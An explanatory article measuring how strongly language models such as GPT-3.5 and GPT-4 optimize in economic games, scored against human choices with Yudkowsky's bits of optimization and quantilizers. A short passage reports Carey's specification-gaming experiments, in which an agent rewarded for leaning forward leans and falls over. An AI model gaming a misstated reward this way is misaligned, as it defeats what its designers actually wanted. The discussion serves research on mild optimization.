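# Language models in economic games: human choices as a yardstick for how strongly a model optimizes

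## The games and how people play them

Economic games are short experiments in which people divide, invest or pool small sums of money under fixed rules. Economists and psychologists have run them for decades, often with students, to find out how much people act on self-interest and how much they care about fairness or what others get. More recently, researchers have given the same games to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared their answers with what people do. The interest is partly practical. Affonso (2026) points out in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that companies have begun to let such models shop and negotiate for customers, so how a model divides money can affect what the customer gets.

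A model can make the same choice whether or not it is optimizing strongly. Suppose a chatbot with $100 to divide always gives away $50. It may be optimizing hard for fairness, so that even $49 would be a failure. It may be settling for a division that is good enough, and would have accepted $40 as readily. Or it may be repeating a norm about sharing that appeared many times in its training text, without anything like a goal. Knowing how people choose in the same game helps somewhat to distinguish these explanations, because a choice that one person in a thousand makes calls for a different explanation than one that one person in six makes.

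### Dividing a sum: the dictator and ultimatum games

In the dictator game, one player (the dictator) receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Since the recipient cannot retaliate or repay, a dictator who wants only money gives nothing. Experimenters usually interpret a gift as altruism or as obedience to a rule about sharing.

Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the results of more than a hundred dictator game experiments. Dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average, but 36% of dictators gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half, 5% gave everything, and the remaining 42% gave other amounts. The average also varied considerably with the circumstances. In Engel's regression, dictators gave about 17 percentage points less when they had earned the money themselves, and about 9 points more when the instructions presented the recipient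 as deserving.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and a responder either accepts it, so that both collect their shares, or rejects it, so that both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, because players work out the last move first and then the move before it.

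People do not play this way. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, collected 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4% of the sum and an average rejection rate of 16.2%. In the earliest of those experiments, from 1982, one responder turned down 1.20 German marks out of 4. Raising the stakes from the smallest sum in the collection (0.0035% of a country's yearly income per head) to the largest (17.6%) lowers the offered share by less than 6 percentage points. Average offers vary more between studies, from 26% in one Peruvian sample to 51% in a Japanese one.

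A generous offer in the ultimatum game is harder to interpret than a generous gift in the dictator game, because low offers risk rejection and so even a purely selfish proposer has a reason to be generous. If responders always accept $40 out of $100 but accept $10 only half the time, offering $40 earns the proposer $60, while offering $10 earns $45 on average. The minimal offer earns the proposer the most only against responders who would accept anything, and the rejection rates show that many people would not. The 12-point gap between the average dictator gift and the average ultimatum offer is a rough estimate of how much the responder's veto raises offers, though the two averages come from different experiments with different participants.

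### Cooperating at a cost: trust, public goods and the prisoner's dilemma

In the trust game, an investor receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to pass to a second player, the banker. The experimenter triples that amount, and the banker decides how much of the tripled money to send back. A banker who wants only money returns nothing, so an investor who expects this passes on nothing, and the pair loses the gain from tripling.

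*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combines 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. According to figures that Affonso takes from the human literature, investors pass on about 50% of their money and bankers return about 37% of the tripled amount, slightly more than the one third that investors need to break even. If an investor with $10 passes on $5, the banker receives $15 and, at the average rate, returns $5.55. The investor ends up with $10.55, a gain of only $0.55, but the pair's joint income doubles from $10 to $20.

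A public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses a version in which four players each receive 20 points and choose how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool gives each player 0.4 points, regardless of who contributed it. A player who contributes a point therefore loses 0.6 points on balance and gives the other three 1.2 points between them. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 points, against 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 points and the contributors with 24 each. A player therefore maximizes their own points in a single round by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

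Human players contribute 37.7% of their endowment on average, according to Affonso's summary of the literature. Bin Tareaf notes that people start near half of their endowment and contribute less as the rounds go by. Many are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to, and therefore have less reason to contribute once they see others holding back.

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the choice to two options. Both players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and neither knows what the other will do. These are a player's own points in the version that both Affonso and Bin Tareaf gave to language models:

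| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so economists call it the dominant strategy. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) state the general conditions in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating against a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. They also require 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation yields the largest total.

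In one-shot games, where the players meet only once, about 37% of people cooperate. Affonso takes this figure from the meta-analytic literature. The main reference there is Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), which covers 96 studies and more than 3,500 participants. Mengel found that in one-shot games, the best predictor of how much cooperation varied between studies was risk, meaning how much a cooperator loses if the other player defects. In a post for LSE's business blog, Mengel interpreted this to mean that people hold back mostly because they fear exploitation and much less because they are greedy.

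That result has not held up very well. Gächter and colleagues reanalyzed the 73 games in Mengel's data that people had played once or with changing partners. Only 36 met both of the conditions above, and in those games the effect of risk shrank to a fraction of its size and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample was smaller. They then ran their own experiments, varying one feature of the payoffs at a time. A larger gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection raised cooperation most reliably. These controlled experiments seem to deserve more weight, since the studies in Mengel's collection differed in many things besides payoffs.

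Among the Nottingham students in the experiments, 49% cooperated when mutual cooperation earned 500, mutual defection 200 and betraying a cooperator 600. Only 28% cooperated when mutual defection earned 400 and betrayal 800. Human cooperation rates therefore depend on the payoffs, and 37% is a fair benchmark for a model only if the payoffs in its prompt resemble those the human players faced.

Many experiments with models also repeat the dilemma for five or ten rounds. Backward induction still implies defecting in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect then, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. But this assumes that the other player reasons the same way. Against someone who cooperates until the other player defects, a player earns more by cooperating until the final round and then defecting.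 Human cooperation in such games declines over time, and Affonso puts the typical rate in the final round at 10 to 20%.

### What the averages hide

Each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma either cooperates or defects, so a cooperation rate of 37% means that 37% of players cooperated. The same people don't always make the same choice, either. When Gächter and colleagues had students play eight versions with different payoffs, 25% defected in all eight, 8% cooperated in all eight, and the other 67% switched between the two.

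Choices in the dictator game cluster at a few amounts. By Engel's figures, 58% of dictators give nothing, half or all of the money. A model that always gave 28% would therefore match the human average but behave like few people, while one that always gave half would miss the average by 22 percentage points but make the same choice as one dictator in six. Clustering also means that a small difference in money can be a large difference in rank. If the dictator has $100, gifts of $49 and $51 are only $2 apart, but everyone who gives exactly half ranks between them.

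Choices clump similarly in other games. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which uses data from classroom games with 88,595 players, reports that human choices generally have several peaks, and that investors in the trust game tend toward one extreme or the other. The meta-analysis does not establish how strongly offers clump in the ultimatum game, because most of the underlying papers did not report the spread of offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues call averages a crude summary of ultimatum data and say they would have liked to have the variance.

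Many people split the sum evenly, and as with the chatbot, a single choice doesn't show why. Some may care a great deal about equality, while others may simply be following the usual custom for sharing.

### How a language model plays

These experiments use three kinds of language model. Developers train the first kind, a base model, only to predict text. If it receives the rules of a dictator game, it continues the document in a plausible way, which might mean choosing an amount to give or writing another paragraph of instructions.

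A chat-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further on instructions and on human or AI preferences between answers, to act as an assistant. Some papers call such models "aligned". A chat-tuned model normally answers when asked how much it would give, and the preferences used in its training may well affect the amount.

Reasoning models have had extra training to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In a game, they may list the payoffs of each option and work through what the other player is likely to do. Most have also had chat tuning, so the labels "reasoning model" and "chat model" overlap.

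Researchers have these models play by describing the game in a text prompt and recording the choice in the reply. Mei and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same instructions that their human subjects had read. For the prisoner's dilemma, Affonso labels the two options with arbitrary letters, such as J and F, instead of "cooperate" and "defect". Each prompt contains the points for each combination of choices, both players' earlier moves and a request for a choice in the current round. The neutral labels remove an obvious moral cue, though a model may still recognize the game from its payoffs.

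A single reply is weak evidence of how a model plays, because the software draws each word at random from probabilities that the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how much these draws vary. Bin Tareaf sets it to 0.7 in most runs, which allows different answers to the same prompt. Researchers therefore repeat the games many times. Mei and colleagues had each chatbot play each role 30 times, in separate sessions. Thirty answers from one model resemble one person answering thirty times (within-subject variation), whereas the human data mostly consist of one answer each from many people (between-subject variation). A model's answers could therefore vary much less than the human ones even if the model were no more consistent than an individual person.

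The other difference is money. Researchers cannot pay a chatbot, so Mei and colleagues asked how it would behave in each role, and the $100 in the prompt is hypothetical. Experimenters consider real stakes important when they study people. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded every study without real money at stake from their meta-analysis, reasoning that such studies measure behavior in a hypothetical situation. The model's partner is often imaginary too, and Johnson and Mislin found that people send significantly different amounts in the trust game when their counterpart is simulated. Calling a model's choice to "keep" the whole sum selfish therefore means only that the choice ranks highest by the payoffs written in the prompt.

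## How a place in a distribution becomes a measure of optimization

A choice can rank highest by the payoffs in the prompt even if a third of people would also make it. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a number that accounts for this. A strong optimizer brings about outcomes that it prefers and that would rarely happen without it, so the number depends on how rare an outcome at least that good would be.

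### From a ranking to bits

The calculation starts from an ordering, a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best by some goal. The tail share is the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved. The score, in bits of optimization, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the tail share.

An agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes has a tail share of 2/8 and scores log2(4) = 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each additional bit halves the tail share, so 10 bits corresponds to one outcome in 1,024 and 20 bits to about one in a million.

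Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because real optimization produces outcomes that are extremely unlikely by chance. Randomly shuffling a book's letters would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let scores from unrelated tasks be added. If an agent achieves a one-in-four outcome (2 bits) in one task and a one-in-eight outcome (3 bits) in an unrelated task, the combined outcome is one in 32, which is 5 bits.

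The original definition ranks outcomes, but a game experiment records choices. Yudkowsky allows choices to be ranked instead if one knows what each leads to on average. In the dictator game, the gift determines both payoffs. In the ultimatum game, ranking offers by the proposer's own payoff also requires an assumption about which offers responders reject.

### What to compare a choice with

Counting outcomes gives each one the same weight, which leads to odd results. Suppose a dictator with $100 can give any whole number of dollars. Of the 101 possible gifts, giving nothing leaves the dictator with the highest payoff, so it scores 6.66 bits. If the rules also allow cents, there are 10,001 possible gifts and the same choice scores 13.29 bits.

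Later versions of the measure therefore replace the count with a default distribution, the probability of each outcome if the agent were absent or did nothing in particular. The tail share becomes the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. Yudkowsky's post already describes the score as how surprising the outcome would be if no optimization were going on.

In economic games, the choices of human players can serve as the reference distribution against which we rank a single choice. The tail share is then the fraction of people who do at least as well by the stated ordering, and it no longer depends on how finely the rules divide the money.

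Choosing the default distribution is arguably most of the problem, because to know how likely an outcome would be without optimization, one must already know which outcomes are easy or hard to reach. Human choices are also a peculiar default, since many players are themselves trying to earn money or to be fair. Bits scored against human choices therefore measure how much further a choice goes toward a goal than people usually go, and a player could optimize competently and still score close to zero. Yudkowsky points out a related effect when people judge intelligence. They give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would have great trouble finding it.

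### Scoring gifts in the dictator game

This worked example uses Engel's figures, in which 36% of dictators gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. The overall average implies that the other 42% gave about 35% of the money on average. Most of them probably gave less than half, and the scores below assume that all of them did.

Smaller gifts rank higher when gifts are ranked by the dictator's own payoff. Giving nothing then has a tail share of 36%, while giving half has a tail share of 95%, because only the dictators who gave everything kept less. The order reverses when gifts are ranked by the partner's payoff, and giving half has a tail share of 22% (the 17% who gave half and the 5% who gave everything). When gifts are ranked by equality, they rank higher the smaller the difference between the two players' final amounts, so an even split ranks first and giving nothing ties with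 giving everything for last.

| Gift | Bits by own payoff | Bits by partner's payoff | Bits by equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.07 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| Everything | 0 | 4.32 | 0 |

The even split scores from 0.07 to 2.56 bits, depending on which goal the scorer assumes. A fourth ordering, by the two players' combined payoff, would give every gift 0 bits, because the total is always $100.

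The scores depend somewhat on the assumption about the 42%. If a tenth of all dictators had given more than half but less than everything, an even split would score 0.23 bits by own payoff and 1.64 bits by the partner's payoff. The scores for the best choice in each column would stay the same.

Someone who picks the ordering after seeing the choice can make almost anything look optimized. For example, any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits under an ordering that ranks that sequence first. Yudkowsky uses such a sequence to ask how one could know that no mind wanted it. The ordering therefore must not be based on the choice being scored, and researchers who infer it from a model's behavior need to check it against further choices.

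### The highest possible score

The best scores in the three columns differ a lot, at 1.47, 4.32 and 2.56 bits. The tail share of any choice includes everyone who chose the best option, because they did at least as well. If a fraction p of people chose the best option, no tail share can be smaller than p, so no choice can score more than log2(1/p) bits.

A dictator who wants only money can score at most 1.47 bits, however capable or determined, because 36% of people also keep everything. One who wants only to benefit the recipient can reach 4.32 bits, because far fewer people give everything away. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that generous dictators optimize three times as hard.

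A comment under Yudkowsky's post describes an AI whose only goal is to make sure that a certain coin does not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a structure around a star to power endless checks that the coin is gone. Its score is still slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin had about a 50% chance of not coming up heads anyway.

The prisoner's dilemma limits the score about as much as the coin does. In the human data of Mei and colleagues, 45.12% of players cooperated in the first of five rounds and 54.88% defected. If the ordering ranks cooperation first, cooperating scores log2(1/0.4512) = 1.15 bits and defecting scores 0. If it ranks defection first, defecting scores 0.87 bits and cooperating scores 0. No single move can score more than 1.15 bits relative to these players.

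These limits depend on the human sample. Measured against the Nottingham students of Gächter and colleagues, cooperation would score 1.03 bits under the payoffs that led 49% of them to cooperate and 1.84 bits under the payoffs that led 28% to cooperate, although the player does the same thing in both cases.

Repeating the game does not straightforwardly help. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collected 50 answers from each of several chatbots, and three of the chatbots cooperated every time. Each of those three chatbots' answers scores 1.15 bits against the human cooperation rate of 45.12%, and adding one chatbot's 50 scores as if they were unrelated achievements gives 57 bits. Another comment under the 2008 post illustrates this problem with a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states. The machine scores 3 bits for one run and 6 for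 two, though it has become no stronger. Dividing by the number of runs fixes this but brings the chatbots back to 1.15 bits.

Repeated choices are better compared with the repeated choices of individual people. Among the Nottingham students who played eight versions of the dilemma, 8% cooperated in all eight, so doing the same scores 3.6 bits against real individuals. If each move were an independent draw with a 45.12% chance of cooperation, the same record would score 9.2 bits. The gap is approximate because the payoffs in the two data sets differ, but it exists mostly because some people cooperate consistently. Defecting in all eight, which 25% of the students did, scores 2 bits.

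The size of the human sample also limits the measure, because large scores depend on the choices of very few people. Even with 88,595 players, an option that only one person chose would score about 16 bits, and an option that nobody chose would have a tail share of zero and no finite score.

The score also doesn't measure effort. One reader of Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits of output. In the first, all digits must be the same, so only two outputs are correct and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Far more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although most people would consider this task harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who sees the short program that solves it, and that it would be harder than the second for someone trying outputs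 blindly. Similarly, a player who follows the rule "give half" gets every bit available for equality without calculating anything.

### A randomly drawn person as a control

An ordinary person would score more than zero bits, so a score of 1.15 bits has to be compared with that baseline before it can be judged as evidence of optimization.

If the reference distribution is continuous, no two people tie, and the tail share u of a person drawn at random is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. That person's score, log2(1/u), is then 1/ln(2) on average, or about 1.44 bits. Half of people score above 1 bit, a quarter above 2, and one in 32 above 5. The average is positive because there are no negative scores to offset the high ones.

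These people simply chose as they normally would, and the ordering can be one that none of them cares about. A small positive score is therefore not enough to show optimization. A model's score needs to be clearly above the random-person average under an ordering chosen in advance.

Ties lower the average human score, so each game needs its own control. In the prisoner's dilemma, if cooperation ranks first, a random person has a 45.12% chance of scoring 1.15 bits and otherwise scores 0, which averages 0.52 bits. A chatbot that always cooperates then beats the human average by 0.63 bits, the largest margin possible. If defection ranks first, the human average is 0.48 bits.

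For the dictator game, Engel's shares give only a range of bits, because they don't specify the other amounts, which 42% of dictators gave. If all of these dictators gave less than half, a random dictator averages 0.7 to 0.9 bits when measured by own payoff, 0.75 to 1.06 by equality, and 0.86 to 1.12 by the partner's payoff. By own payoff, a player who keeps everything is therefore only 0.6 to 0.8 bits above a random dictator, even though no other choice earns more money.

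### The best of n draws

The score is more concrete when read as the number of random people one would have to draw to find a choice this good. If someone draws n people from a continuous distribution and keeps the highest-ranked choice, the expected tail share of that choice is 1/(n+1). This is because the expected tail share equals the probability that one more random person would beat the best of the n, and all n+1 people are equally likely to be the best.

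The best of nine people thus has an expected tail share of 10%. The same relation converts a tail share into a number of people. When choices are ranked by the partner's payoff, giving everything has a tail share of 5%, which corresponds to roughly the most generous of 19 people. Keeping everything has a tail share of 36%, which corresponds to the most selfish of fewer than two.

The average score of the best of n draws is 1.44 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) bits. This is 1.44 bits for one draw, which is the average for a random person, 4.2 for ten draws, and 10.8 for a thousand. Once n is large, doubling it adds only about one bit. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a blog post about building AI systems this way, concludes that selecting among many samples yields few bits for the considerable computation it requires.

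When many people tie for the most extreme choice, additional draws soon stop making a difference. Among ten random dictators, the chance that at least one keeps everything is 98.8%, so the most selfish of ten is almost impossible to tell apart from the most selfish of ten million.

A related procedure draws from the reference distribution until it reaches an acceptable choice. It resembles a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. If a fraction w of the reference distribution is acceptable, the procedure needs 1/w draws on average. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyzes the selection of language model outputs and proves that the resulting distribution has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of log(1/w) from the reference. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In base 2, log(1/w)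 is the formula for the score, with the acceptable share in place of the tail share.

The paper also shows that a choice selected in this way beats a random draw from the reference with probability 1 − w/2, counting ties as half a win. For a dictator who accepts only the whole sum, w is 36%, so the dictator beats a random person 82% of the time.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the same idea to describe an agent that optimizes only to a limited degree. This agent, called a quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, suggests a reference distribution of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The agent would then be a compromise between a human and a maximizer, which always picks the option ranked highest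 by its goal.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule. The agent ranks the actions by the stated goal and finds the threshold where the top fraction q begins. An action above the threshold gets its reference probability divided by q, an action below it gets zero, and the action at the threshold gets whatever probability is left. With q = 1, the agent imitates the reference distribution. As q approaches zero, it picks the best action that ever occurs in the reference.

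A 0.1-quantilizer that uses Engel's dictators as its reference and ranks gifts by the partner's payoff gives everything half the time, because the 5% of dictators who gave everything make up half of the top tenth. Otherwise it splits the money evenly, because the rest of the top tenth gave half. If it ranks gifts by its own payoff instead, it always keeps everything, because everyone in the top tenth gave nothing. The same is true for any q up to 0.36, so within that range nobody could distinguish a mild optimizer of its own payoff from a maximizer by watching it play this game.

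Under this rule, a quantilizer never takes an action with more than 1/q times its reference probability, which limits the damage from a badly chosen goal. According to MIRI, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the reference distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The guarantee is only as good as the reference distribution, and Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

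Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one of them, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize this reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations did better than the maximizing agents in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

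The bound can also be used in reverse, to infer q from a model's choices in an economic game. If a quantilizer always splits the money evenly, and 17% of people do, then q can be at most 0.17, whatever its goal. If it always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, q can be at most 0.45. But this inference has to assume that the model is a quantilizer, because a program that printed "50" in answer to every question would satisfy the same bound.

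### Tail shares and likelihood ratios

Yudkowsky wrote that the measure can be used directly in Bayesian updating, so that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter objected that this repeats a well-known mistake about p-values. The tail share is the probability of an outcome at least this good without optimization. A Bayesian update requires the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the particular outcome that occurred if there is an optimizer with its probability without optimization.

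In the reader's example, an outcome scores 10 bits, which is a tail share of 1/1,024. This outcome is evidence against an optimizer if any optimizer that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, even though the small tail share looks like strong evidence for one. The reader added that the original reasoning works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits, an assumption that would need stating.

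The objection seems correct, and it matters even in the dictator game. Suppose a player gives away $1 out of $100. If we rank choices by the player's own payoff, the tail share is the 36% of people who give nothing plus those who give up to a dollar, so the score is probably close to the maximum of 1.47 bits. Yet the player can't be maximizing their own payoff, because someone who did would keep the dollar.

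An even split scores 2.18 bits by the partner's payoff, and a maximizer of that payoff would never choose it. The 0.1-quantilizer for the same goal chooses it half the time, compared with 17% of people, so the quantilizer is about 2.9 times as likely as a random person to split evenly. The same choice, with the same score, therefore rules out the maximizer but is mild evidence for the quantilizer.

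The score and the likelihood ratio agree when a player picks the best option. The tail share is then the fraction of people who pick that option, and a maximizer would pick it with certainty, so the likelihood ratio for a maximizer over a random person is one divided by the tail share. When the goal is equality and the player chooses an even split, the ratio is 1/0.17, or 5.9. Someone who started with a 10% chance that the player maximizes equality, and a 90% chance that it chooses like a random person, should raise the 10% to about 40% after one even split.

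This calculation considers only two explanations. A player who follows a norm of sharing equally also gives half with near certainty, so the likelihood ratio between that player and an equality maximizer is about 1, even after thirty even splits in a row.

The likelihood ratio also requires knowing how the model behaves. Mei and colleagues make this point in a footnote about their test, in which an interrogator sees one choice by a chatbot and one by a person and guesses that the choice more common among people is the person's. A chatbot that always made the most common human choice would win or tie every time, but an interrogator who knew its habits and applied Bayes' rule would always identify it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a defection is 1.8 times as likely from a chatbot that always defects as from a random person.

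Yudkowsky recognized that consistency alone is little evidence of a goal. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to come up heads adds nothing. Describing a system as having a goal becomes useful when its final outcome stays predictable even after someone disturbs it in ways that make its next steps hard to predict.

The dictator game allows a simple disturbance of this kind. Suppose the dictator has $100 and the recipient already has $20. A gift of $40 now leaves both players with $60. A player who cares about equality should therefore give $40 instead of $50, while a player who has only learned to give half should still give $50. In the ordinary game, both would give $50 and score the same number of bits.

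## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against 88,595 human players

In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, Mei, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 play the dictator in 30 separate sessions. It gave away $50 of its $100 every time. Later researchers have reused both the study's games and its human data.

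### The models and the students

The team tested March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which the paper calls ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4. Both are chat-tuned models that predate the first reasoning models. OpenAI shut down the GPT-4 snapshot on March 26, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, so outside researchers can no longer simply rerun the experiment on it.

The human choices come from MobLab, an online platform that teachers use to run economics experiments in class. The data cover 15,236 sessions in 59 countries between 2015 and 2023, but 8,687 of them were in the United States. Most players were college or high school students, which Mei and colleagues list as a limitation. The team could not pay the models, but this matters less here than in a comparison with laboratory experiments, because MobLab leaves rewards to the instructor and classes often play without real money.

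The models received the same instructions as the students, plus a request for one concrete choice in square brackets. Each session started fresh, with the standard system prompt (a background instruction for the whole session) describing the model as a helpful assistant. The team ran 30 sessions per role by default, but collected 90 valid answers for the prisoner's dilemma. In the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, 12.67% of GPT-3.5's replies and 1.33% of GPT-4's contained no valid choice. The team dropped these without replacing them, so some GPT-3.5 averages use slightly fewer than 30 answers.

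### What the models chose

The table gives average choices. The trust and public goods figures for people and for GPT-4 follow from the average payoffs that Mei and colleagues report. In the trust game, for example, every dollar invested adds two dollars to the pair's joint income, so a joint income of $187.36 implies an average investment of $43.68.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
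| Gift as dictator, out of $100 | $26 | $35 | $50 |
| Investment in the trust game, out of $100 | $44 | $36 | $46 |
| Amount returned as banker, out of $150 | $59 | $113 | $89 |
| Contribution to the public good, out of $20 | $9.0 | $11.2 | $10.3 |
| Cooperation in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma | 45.1% | 76.7% | 91.7% |

GPT-3.5's gifts in the dictator game varied more than GPT-4's. It most often gave $30, but its gifts ranged from $20 to $80. In the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse, it raised its average offer to about $45. People also offer more in that game than they give as dictators. GPT-4 offered $50 in both games.

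Giving away half costs a dictator money, but offering half was profitable in the ultimatum game because many students rejected low offers. Against randomly drawn students, GPT-4's offer earned it $45.98 on average, close to the most any offer could earn, while human proposers averaged $33.51. GPT-4's behavior as a proposer is therefore consistent with a goal of earning money, a goal of equality, or a habit of splitting evenly. Its behavior as a dictator rules out the first, at least as a goal it pursues in both games.

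Asked as a responder for the lowest offer it would accept, GPT-4 most often answered $1, although a second group of its answers was at $50. Fewer than a fifth of the students would accept as little as $1, and their most common answer was close to $50. GPT-3.5 most often answered $30. A responder who cares only about money would accept $1, but accepting every offer also helps the proposer, so GPT-4's answer can still be consistent with generosity. On average, GPT-4 earned more than human responders did ($37.60 against $35.19) and also left proposers more ($39.60 against $33.51). Rejecting an offer makes sense only for a responder who is willing to give up money to punish an unequal offer or to avoid ending up with less than the proposer. GPT-4 often was not willing to do so, although it never proposed an unequal split itself. This does not fit well with the idea that it was optimizing for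 equality across the games.

In the trust game, GPT-4 usually invested exactly half, whereas students tended to invest very little or everything. GPT-3.5 invested about $7 less than people on average, although one figure caption in the paper describes both models as investing more. As bankers, both models were much more generous than people. When the investment was $50, the banker had $150 to divide. GPT-4 usually returned $100 (the investment plus half of the profit) or, less often, $75 (half of the total). GPT-3.5 also returned $100 most often, and occasionally returned all $150. When the investment rose to $100, GPT-4 split the total evenly more often, so it returned a smaller share than before, while human bankers tended to return a larger one.

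The gap between the models and the students was smallest in the public goods game. Each of four players could contribute up to $20, and each received half of the group's total contribution. Both models most often contributed $10, and their averages were one or two dollars above the students' average.

The gap was large in the prisoner's dilemma. Players chose between cards labeled "push" (cooperate) and "pull" (defect). They got $400 each if both cooperated and $300 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $700 and the cooperator got nothing. Against a randomly drawn student, defecting in the first round earns $480 on average and cooperating earns $180. GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of sessions, so it averaged $205 while its partner averaged $531. Two randomly matched students averaged $345 each.

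GPT-4 punished betrayal, but only briefly. When the partner defected in the first round, GPT-4 defected in the second round of every session it had opened with cooperation. In the third round, after a second defection by the partner, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in 25 of 30 sessions and GPT-3.5 in 14 of 30. The partner then cooperated twice, and in the fifth and last round both models cooperated at the same rates as in the third, although the partner could no longer retaliate against a defection.

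Many students gave nothing as dictators, returned nothing as bankers or contributed nothing to the public good, but neither model ever did any of these. When the team fitted a payoff weight b to the choices, weighting both players' payoffs equally predicted both models best. The models did sometimes make selfish moves in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4 defected in 8.3% of first rounds and GPT-3.5 in 23.3%.

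The same study also gave both models a standard personality questionnaire and compared their scores with those of a different group of people. GPT-4 scored higher on agreeableness than 32.4% of them, and GPT-3.5 higher than 17.2%. A model can therefore play more cooperatively than most people while describing itself as less cooperative than most.

### A Turing test without a judge

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human interrogator converses with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran that version, and three AI systems with suitable prompts convinced the interrogators at least half the time. The test for the economic games involves no conversation and no human judge. It is a calculation, which works as follows for each game and role:

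1. Draw one choice at random from the model's answers and one from the human data.
2. Look up how common each of the two choices is among people.
3. Guess that the more common choice came from the person. The model wins if its own choice is the more common one, loses if it is the rarer one, and ties if they are equally common, which usually means that both made the same choice.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and record the shares of wins, ties and losses.

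The team also ran the test with two human choices as a benchmark. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) replaces the random draws with an exact formula. If p(k) is the share of people who chose option k, and q(k) is the share of the model's answers on that option, the win rate is the sum of q(k) × p(l) over all pairs of options k and l where p(k) > p(l).

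In the prisoner's dilemma, students defected 54.88% of the time and GPT-4 defected 8.33% of the time. When their choices are paired at random, GPT-4 wins if it defects and the student cooperates, which happens in 8.33% × 45.12% = 3.8% of pairings. It loses if it cooperates and the student defects, which happens in 91.67% × 54.88% = 50.3% of pairings. The remaining 45.9% are ties.

These are GPT-4's results by role:

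| Role | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% |
| Ultimatum proposer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% |
| Ultimatum responder | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% |
| Trust investor | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| Trust banker | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Public goods | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% |
| Average, including a game about risk | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |

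On average, comparing two human choices produced 39.5% wins, 21.1% ties and 39.5% losses. GPT-4 won or tied more often than a random person did, so Mei and colleagues conclude that it passed. GPT-3.5 failed, with 30.0% wins, 24.7% ties and 45.3% losses. GPT-4's results varied a lot across games. It lost about two thirds of the time as an investor and hardly ever won in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why passing does not mean matching

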